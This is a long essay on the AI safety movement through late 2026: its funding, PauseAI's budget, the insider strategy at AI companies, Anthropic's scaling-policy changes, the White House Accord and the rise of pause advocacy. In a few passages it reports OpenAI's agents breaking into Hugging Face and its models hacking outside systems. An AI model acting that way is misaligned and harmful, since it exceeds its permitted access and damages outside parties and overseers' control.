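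Comparable budgets are hard to find. The table draws on Campos and Schiff, PauseAI's appeal and its leaders' replies to readers, and Stan's 2026 news report, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk | $330 million | 2016 to 2023 | Campos and Schiff |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, a technical safety group | $36 million | one grant, in use in 2026 | Stan |
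| The Future of Life Institute's total spending | $17 million | 2024 | da Rui and Fournes |
| ControlAI, which briefs politicians and campaigns in public | roughly ten times PauseAI's budget | mid-2026 | da Rui and Fournes |
| PauseAI | under $600,000 | 2023 to mid-2026 | da Rui and Fournes |

Open Philanthropy's $330 million over eight years averages about $41 million a year. PauseAI's $600,000 over three years averages at most about $200,000 a year, or about 0.5% as much.

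Other donors also funded the field. Around January 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. If that was also true in earlier years, the whole field had less than $82 million a year, and PauseAI's budget equalled roughly 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of it. The field's spending has probably grown since 2023, which would make the true share even smaller.

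That share covers only one group, not all campaigning. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own budget and three employees, and the Future of Life Institute is far richer than either. These figures can't be divided cleanly between research, policy and public advocacy, because organisations such as the Future of Life Institute do all three. It is safest to conclude only that, until 2026, the group trying to build a membership in more than 15 countries had received less money in total than a sixtieth of a single grant that a technical group could get.

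### What charity law allows

US tax law explains a little of this. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3), but such a charity may not take sides in elections and may spend only a limited amount on lobbying. Most charities can choose to have that limit set by a fixed scale, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 of yearly spending and smaller shares of the rest, falling in steps to 5%, with a total cap of $1 million. They may spend only a quarter of this allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a particular law.

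On that scale, a charity with a budget of $200,000 can spend $40,000 on lobbying, including $10,000 on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that spends $17 million, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2024, just reaches the ceiling and can spend $250,000 on grassroots lobbying. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face stricter rules. They pay a heavy tax on any lobbying and cannot earmark grants for it. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction.

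The tax rules influence where donors give. One reader of PauseAI's appeal was considering giving to PauseAI US instead because it is a 501(c)(3) charity and most of the reader's money was in a donor-advised fund, which in practice pays out to charities.

Still, the rules don't restrict most campaigning. A charity can hold marches, make films, recruit members and argue in general terms for a treaty without this counting as lobbying. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against autonomous weapons for years as a charity. Open Philanthropy also had a sister organisation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, that could fund lobbying and did so on other issues. The law made lobbying more expensive, but donors could have funded the rest of a campaign at no extra cost.

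### The second big donor

For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to have two large funders. In February, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million within a year. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, groups counting on its grants never received them, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

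Campos and Schiff use the scandal as an example of what can happen to a movement that relies on a few rich people, and suggest that a broader base of supporters would make it more resilient. In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (August 2026), Dina described effective altruism as still recovering from the scandal.

The field lost its second donor, the Future Fund, in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing was bad for anyone who hoped to reach the public, which was just becoming interested in AI. There is little reason to think the Future Fund would have paid for mass campaigning, since its staff came from the same circles as Open Philanthropy's. But it made its own funding decisions, and without it, a group that Open Philanthropy turned down was roughly back where it would have been in 2016.

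### Who paid for campaigning

Much of the money for public campaigning came from a donation of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency created as a joke. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the coins to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, when they were worth more than $600 million on paper. Even after a large loss on the sale, the institute would have had enough to cover its 2024 level of spending for decades, so it no longer needed to persuade grantmakers that its work was wise.

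The Future of Life Institute passed some of its money on to other campaigners. About two years after its founding, PauseAI announced a grant from the institute and advertised four paid positions. PauseAI had more than 600 members by then.

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, is the field's other important independent donor, and gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He was independent of Open Philanthropy but had financial ties to the industry as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

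Small donors have supplied much less. PauseAI's French branch, which the organisation calls its first self-supporting branch, has more than a hundred paying members and some staff on its own payroll. But the international organisation could fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026, and the branch had no money for the months after that, according to *one year of pauseai uk*.

Campaigners can also drive away donors from within the field. PauseAI US's director publicly tells people who work for AI companies that their work is morally wrong, as a colleague confirmed in the comments on PauseAI's funding appeal. One commenter, who had been criticized this way after attending a conference with Anthropic employees, said they would never donate to the group while the director remained. Another liked the approach and was looking for a cause that "will not shortly be inundated with Anthropic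 money", a description PauseAI US seemed to fit.

Independence from Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, does not by itself predict a willingness to campaign. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had no money from it before 2016, and neither campaigned for limits on advanced AI. Taking its money did not stop other groups from campaigning either. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015, the year the institute published its letter against autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Safety also took Open Philanthropy's money and organised a public statement on extinction in 2023.

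Independence does seem to matter for what a group will demand. The Center's statement named a priority but did not ask for a law, while the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which asked for a halt, had other funders. But a group that wants a halt may never apply to a cautious funder, or may apply and be refused, so its independence could be a result of its views. The institute had already shown an interest in campaigning six years before Buterin's gift, which let it campaign on a scale that no small donor could have supported.

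### The case for paying advocates

By 2025 some people in the field were directly attacking how it divided its spending. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington that was running out of money. In a series of posts on LessWrong, he estimated that there were about three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought researchers had produced plenty of proposals, but too few people were turning them into bills and persuading legislators to pass them. He partly blamed grantmakers who had mostly come from research and knew little about politics.

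Green-Lowe had an obvious stake in the answer, and a headcount cannot show what more funding would achieve. Legislators also need sound proposals before anyone can usefully press them, and a clumsy lobbyist can lose the support of a sympathetic office for years, a concern similar to Karnofsky's. These are good reasons to choose advocates carefully, but they do little to justify having three times as many researchers, since a report that nobody reads also achieves nothing. Green-Lowe's advocates included professionals who met congressional staff in private, so his ratio is a poor measure of efforts to organise ordinary members of the public, which hardly anyone was funding.

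The replies to PauseAI's appeal a year later were more specific. One reader thought its strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and China and PauseAI works in neither. The reader guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. This is a fair objection to funding one organisation, but it supports funding its American counterpart rather than funding no campaigns.

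Donors also had trouble checking what they would be paying for. PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its campaigns until it introduced an email tool in 2026. In its appeal, PauseAI said that people at an assembly after its London march in February 2026, many of whom had come because of AI's present harms, had converged on a pause "of their own accord". An attendee replied that nobody had converged on anything, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march. Funders who wanted evidence had reason to be wary, but good records cost money, and PauseAI was still setting up a proper database of its contacts at the time of the appeal.

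### Money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's best-known recent grant, to Redwood Research, closely fits the 2016 plan. Stan reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Years of support for technical work had produced a group that was skilled enough to examine a frontier company's systems and that the company was willing to let in. No protest group could have done that job. The foundation's support for some other grantees has been less steady. By early 2025, according to Todd, it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks.

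The next wave of money will come from the AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He says that is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Olson (2026) predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two listings would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

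Anthropic went public in November. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the $2 trillion valuation investors had in mind before the listing, the company's 5% alone would be worth about $100 billion, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported. Most of this money will presumably go to causes other than AI safety. Even so, PauseAI's most ambitious plan would cost $3.5 million a year, less than a twenty-thousandth of that $100 billion.

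Such donors may be unwilling to pay for campaigns against frontier AI, because a treaty that halted development would probably wipe out much of the value of their shares, and with it what they have left to give. Stan worries about independent scrutiny of AI companies for a similar reason, since the money for it now rises and falls with those companies' valuations. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless given money to election groups that favour regulation. But it is much easier to support regulation of one's employer than a halt to its main product.

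Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two older donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also have a lot of money tied up in AI, and asks what would happen to the field if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of such a fall at 10% or higher. Another thought it might not matter much, since safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

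Very little of the new wealth had reached grassroots groups by late November. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called their work arguably the most underfunded in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates used to campaign full-time, which is a reason to trust this description but also to discount it a little. Gates warned that a long shortage of money leads organisations to think small and hold back when they could act. Gates also said the groups needed more money within weeks rather than months, but employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait several months before they can sell their shares.

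PauseAI could not wait that long because, according to its appeal, it expected to run out of money in October 2026. It asked for $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and hold two conferences. About $1 million would also pay for an operations director, a policy director, two regional organisers and a fundraiser, so that the organisation would never again be "one grant away from closing". It is unclear whether PauseAI found the money in time.

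## Working inside companies and governments

Much of the field's money went towards placing careful people close to decisions about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the people this money supported found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government.

### How inside influence is meant to work

The plan starts with donor-funded training. Graduates take jobs at a company, a ministry or a think tank, do useful work and slowly earn the trust of colleagues who do not share all their worries. Then, when a company decides whether to release a model or officials draft a regulation, someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously is already involved and knows the details.

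Working inside companies and governments is attractive when a few private companies do most of the important research, because one trusted adviser may change more than a petition with thousands of signatures could. It also works before the public takes any interest, and a government that suddenly wants an AI policy will turn to whoever has a draft ready.

The careers of two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, show how far the plan could go. Both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team at some point. With other researchers, they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Campos and Schiff credit with helping to bring the subject into mainstream academic research. Both left OpenAI after 2020. Christiano set up the Alignment Research Center, which later incubated an organisation that tests companies' models. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's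 main competitors. People in the field still disagree about whether Anthropic is a success. Some think that it and OpenAI take the risks much more seriously than a company like Meta, while others think these two companies have done more than anyone to bring the danger closer.

People who work on AI safety inside companies and governments can do only what an employer or a minister allows, so they have to stay welcome. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is a little unfair to these insiders when it describes the field as trying to save the world without anyone's permission.

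### The case against making enemies

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists read, made the best-known argument for staying welcome at AI companies in his essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August. He asked readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked this way, with two of its biggest teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more powerful.

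Alexander seriously considered the alternative, in which people who believed that AI could end the world might follow environmentalists and show mild disapproval when a friend took a job building stronger systems, or might campaign for regulation. He pointed out that the EU's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

Alexander's first reason against shaming AI companies was the risk of an arms race. Katja Grace summarised the international version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*: a safety community that tried to slow AI down would mostly slow it down in the United States, and people elsewhere would get ahead. Alexander thought something similar would happen among American companies. A shaming campaign would do most harm to the companies that could be shamed, which in 2022 meant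 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to others, such as Facebook, that cared less about safety. It would also attack the field's friends, whose goodwill helped to keep safety on the laboratories' agenda.

That goodwill matters because safety researchers outside the companies do not build frontier systems, so their methods protect people only if the companies adopt them. Engineers who come to see safety as their opponents' cause may stop hiring people who believe in it and may ignore techniques that work. Antagonizing a powerful industry also makes little sense if speeding up safety research is easier than slowing down everyone else.

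Safety researchers' friendship with the people building AI was sincere as well as useful. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, argues that the two groups are much closer in philosophy than environmentalists and oil companies are. Both want a technological utopia and think AI is the best tool for building it.

Alexander's argument was good against shaming particular companies, but it is much weaker against a law, which would bind Facebook as well as OpenAI and leave only foreign rivals to worry about. It also depends on the friendly companies staying friendly once they had billions of dollars at stake.

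### What access costs

Few people want to call an AI company a danger to humanity when their friends or housemates work there, and these companies are also among the most desirable employers in the field. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that 80,000 Hours, a careers service that came out of effective altruism, lists jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. The job board describes its positions as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems.

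Researchers who stay outside a company may still want to study its models, but the company decides who gets access. An interviewee in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that, for some, work feels "less relevant if you don't have model access".

Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. Donors also have ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic.

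Anyone who sits on a board or advisory committee has another reason for restraint. They might lose their seat if they object loudly, and a more important decision may come up next year, so it seems wise to wait. The same reasoning applies every year, so they could keep waiting indefinitely.

It is hard to measure how much criticism this suppresses, because criticism that people withhold leaves no public record. Insiders do speak out, and Transformer found researchers quick to criticise laboratories whose safeguards they think inadequate. But a company can respond to that complaint by improving its safeguards, while it can't easily satisfy someone who says it should stop building frontier AI. People who think it should stop may also never apply for a job there, in which case the companies' safety teams would say little about stopping even if nobody felt pressure to stay quiet.

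### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The foundation received no shares. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the money would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant depended on the influence that came with it.

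Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation based its reasoning on a forecast that has held up very well: if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

The way the foundation chose OpenAI looks worse. It relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best organisations to get close to. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. To its credit, the foundation disclosed all of this, but the disclosure shows how few independent people there were to warn Karnofsky that OpenAI might become part of the problem.

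Critics of the grant say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI progress, increasing the risk. Its defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money a little earlier or from someone else, as Campos and Schiff recount. On that view, Open Philanthropy hardly changed the pace of AI but gained a say in how OpenAI approached safety.

The defenders are probably right about the money. The $10 million a year was a large contribution, since OpenAI spent only about $30 million in 2017, but its founders had pledged up to $1 billion and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019. The endorsement is harder to dismiss, because the field's main funder had called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us". That must have made it easier for talented people who worried about AI to work there, including on making the models more powerful.

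Outsiders can't judge much of what Karnofsky achieved on the board because its discussions were confidential. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, is the only member of that board who remains, according to Inside Philanthropy.

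The directors used their legal power to remove Altman, but they had not prepared the employees or the investors, and they gave the public too little explanation to gain its support. They could have won, and if Altman had stayed away, many of the grant's critics would probably now call it a bargain. But a board seat turned out to be worth much less than it had seemed in 2017, because the company's staff and its largest investor could overrule the board.

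### Safetywashing

The harshest critics of the inside strategy think companies gain more from it than the public does. They call this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company misleads people into thinking it is good for the environment. A company can safetywash by exaggerating its safety work. Sincere work can have the same effect if the presence of good researchers makes a reckless project look responsible. A commenter on *Beware safety washing* argued that safety teams at the big companies had left the field "far too placated", and that the field should try pushing for a moratorium.

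OpenAI gave the critics their best example. In July 2023 it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Insiders had worked for this kind of commitment, but it was smaller than it sounded, because 20% of OpenAI's computing power in 2023 would be a tiny share of what it expected to have by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024, after the team's two leaders had resigned.

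Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned decades ago not to trust industry, while some people in AI safety still divide AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys". The comparison is imperfect because an oil company's emissions can be measured, whereas experts do not agree on what adequate safety work would look like, which makes an accusation of safetywashing difficult to prove or refute.

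Anthropic (2026) gives the most detailed reply in its assessment of its own safety policy. To comply with the policy, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The policy also required safeguards to be in place before a model could launch, which gave staff a reason to finish them. These protections show that company safety work is more than talk.

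Anthropic's other defence is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy on this point. This could well be true, but every company in the race can say the same about its rivals, and safety research cannot show that it is true of any particular company.

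### Company safety policies

Anthropic published that policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consists of conditional promises. If a model passes a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic must have stricter safeguards. The company also implied that it would pause development if it could not meet its own standard in time. Few ideas from insiders have spread so widely. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and add that these served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for laws in California and New York.

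In February 2026, less than two and a half years after making the promise to pause, Anthropic dropped it in the third version of the policy. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite.

Some of Anthropic's reasons were technical. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests are too weak to show that the models are dangerous. Longer studies finish only after more powerful models have appeared. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs. The other reasons were commercial and political. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

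Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built. It now recommends more demanding safeguards to the whole industry, without promising to adopt them even if other companies don't. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals, and it reports on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert has to review those reports only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still think Anthropic is largely assessing itself. They also point out that a company that blames its competitors for its weaker promises should lobby harder for rules that bind them all. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with honesty but concludes that it has basically given up on hard commitments.

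By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. The safeguards insiders had built by then, such as the filters, remained through every revision, but the promises they had obtained for measures not yet built lasted only until keeping them first looked burdensome.

### Laws and institutions

Insiders had their quickest success in government in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Staff at RAND, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, helped draft it. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, a few well-placed advisers can achieve a great deal in a few months, but the next president can undo it just as fast. Donald Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025 and suffered no visible political damage. Experts supported the order, but it had no constituency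 of voters whom politicians expected to remember the issue at elections.

Britain's AI Security Institute has lasted longer. The government founded it in November 2023 to test advanced models, and it hired technical staff from the leading laboratories. Transformer credits it with inspiring a network of similar institutes in other countries. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, though Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. It probably helps that the institute employs people with rare skills whom any government would want to keep, and that it threatens no one, since it cannot force a company to hand over a model or stop a release.

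The EU's AI Act, which passed in 2024, has the force of law. Safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed its requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. By late 2025, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the Act, but the delay that the European Commission proposed that November mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring. The duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which mattered most to people worried about catastrophe, had already taken effect in August. So the provisions that insiders had championed fared better than news of a retreat suggested. They also fared much better than Biden's order, since undoing a law takes another law.

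Anthropic was more pessimistic in February 2026, writing that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that the subject had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States.

### The White House Accord

Seven months later, the federal government did act. On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

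Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no law enforces it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

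Insiders can claim some credit for the content of what the companies signed. Safety researchers had spent years developing outside evaluations, and organisations able to carry them out existed partly because the field's donors had funded them. Insiders have a weaker claim to credit for the timing, because the companies signed after a series of frightening incidents, when voters were also angry about AI for many other reasons.

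On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The inside strategy had worked as intended insofar as people who understood the danger were present and spoke up, but they had no way to make anyone act on their warnings.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December after meeting with the companies, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The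 commitments remain voluntary. A company can meet the December audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

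## What changed from 2023 on

People in technical AI safety had avoided public campaigning because they lacked an audience, feared looking like cranks, trusted the AI companies, thought they had decades left and put their hope in research. Each reason weakened between 2020 and 2026, at different times for different people. At MIRI, hope in research weakened first.

### Doubts before ChatGPT

In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI (2024) recalls both remarks in a strategy update. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, continuing some small research programmes and writing up its views. MIRI had made the strongest case for research, but lost faith in it about two years before ChatGPT. It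 still did not start a campaign, because the difficulties of an international ban seemed so obvious that it kept what hope it had in a technical solution.

Katja Grace questioned that judgement on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In an essay for AI Impacts, a small research group, she wrote that people worried about extinction had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down. She mocked the double standard with an imaginary conversation in which some people give up after trying for fifteen years to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When somebody asks whether they could try to stop anyone from building the dangerous kind, they admit they may be arrogant but say they aren't delusional enough to try coordinating numerous people.

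Grace thought the first guess about whether slowing down was right should be a strong "probably", though she did not claim to know. She wanted the field to think for a while before writing the idea off. Most of the essay answers objections. Some people thought that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, and she listed human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear energy and strep A vaccines as counterexamples. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Others thought criticism would betray friends at the AI companies. She replied that those friends don't want to destroy the world either, and that if a campaign by the AI safety community would spoil the friendship, people outside the community could run it.

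Her answer to the arms-race argument, which Scott Alexander had made that August, was a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In that game both should build, whatever the other does. Grace then added a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. On average, a player can now expect these results:

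| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither gains by starting to build, so an agreement could last. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% a player should always build, and above 90% a player should never build. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. Extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research, and a more realistic figure would lower the 45% threshold considerably.

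The argument's weakness is that it requires both players to believe in the danger. A rival who puts the risk at 1% may build anyway, and on Grace's figures the worried player should then usually build too. Persuading the rival is therefore very important, and Grace thought persuasion was easier than the field supposed. Before the pandemic she had often talked about AI with Uber drivers, and she could not remember having trouble discussing the risk with strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora had given "an extended rant" on the subject.

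Grace had been arguing with colleagues about this for months and thought they were moving towards her view. The essay weakened what she called a "quasi-taboo" within the field. It gave people who already had doubts a text to cite, in the format the field respected most.

### Spring 2023

ChatGPT drew public attention to the field. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made it harder to believe that there was plenty of time. Both systems were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median forecast put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, nine years away. Short timelines weakened the case for starting a movement, which Yudkowsky had once thought would take decades, but they weakened the case for waiting for the research even more.

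Late that month the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the letter said that point had come.

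Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. The total later reached 31,810, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Eight years earlier, DeepMind's founders had signed the institute's letter on research, which made no demands of them. The new letter warned of job losses and a flood of propaganda as well as loss of control, and said that decisions about these risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

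None of the companies paused as the letter had asked, and Musk announced an AI company of his own less than four months later. This was some evidence that the companies would not slow down just because enough eminent people asked them to. PauseAI began organising volunteers around a similar demand that spring.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article that TIME published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of chips that train the most powerful AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

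The proposed airstrikes caused an uproar, and Yudkowsky added two long notes to defend them. They also answered his own 2008 argument that halting a technology is impossible because it requires everybody's consent. In the second note he repeated that a treaty would not be viable if every country had to join voluntarily. A coalition prepared to bomb holdouts does not need them to join. Frontier AI had also come to depend on huge clusters of chips, which are much easier to find than the small secret project that had worried him in 2008.

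He did not expect any of this to happen. But he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry tended to say, when they first learned of the risk, that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He called this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to get the industry to take the risk seriously.

The field's old fears appeared immediately in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant expected the field to lose credibility with people who sympathized with safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another strongly objected to showing the article to outsiders, and somebody pointed out that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million. A third participant had sent it to four thoughtful friends outside AI and effective altruism. One friend struggled to see why an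 AI would want to kill everyone, but thought a drastic slowdown made sense if experts took the possibility seriously. Another friend wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

Four friends are a tiny sample, though anyone in the field could have run the same test ten years earlier. The wider response pointed the same way. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI, and it came up at a White House press briefing. It called for bombing data centres and still didn't ruin the field, which suggests that looking like a crank was never going to.

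On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google at 75, after a decade there. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Fortune (2023) reported that he had left to speak freely about the dangers. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so his departure did little to weaken trust in the company. But he had not signed the March letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still had the job, which showed how much an insider might be holding back. His warning also made it very hard to dismiss people with such worries as cranks, since few people alive knew more about the technology.

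The Center for AI Safety finished that job on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a short preamble explained that people could find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that the statement aimed to overcome this. Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

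After that, anyone who dismissed extinction from AI as science fiction was also dismissing a concern shared by people building the technology. The statement gave less guidance on what to do next. Three chief executives could sign it because it committed them to nothing, and they went on developing more powerful systems. Some people took their signatures as proof that the companies were responsibly run, while others wondered why anyone should trust a company whose head admits that its work could contribute to human extinction.

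### The companies and Washington

OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 gave the second group a better argument. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. *OpenAI*, a commentary from the business school IMD, noted at the time that all three were known to be concerned about AI's possible harms. Altman had earlier tried to remove Toner from the board after she co-wrote a paper with some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Toner then took her case to the public in a TED talk, where she proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, similar to the one used for plane crashes.

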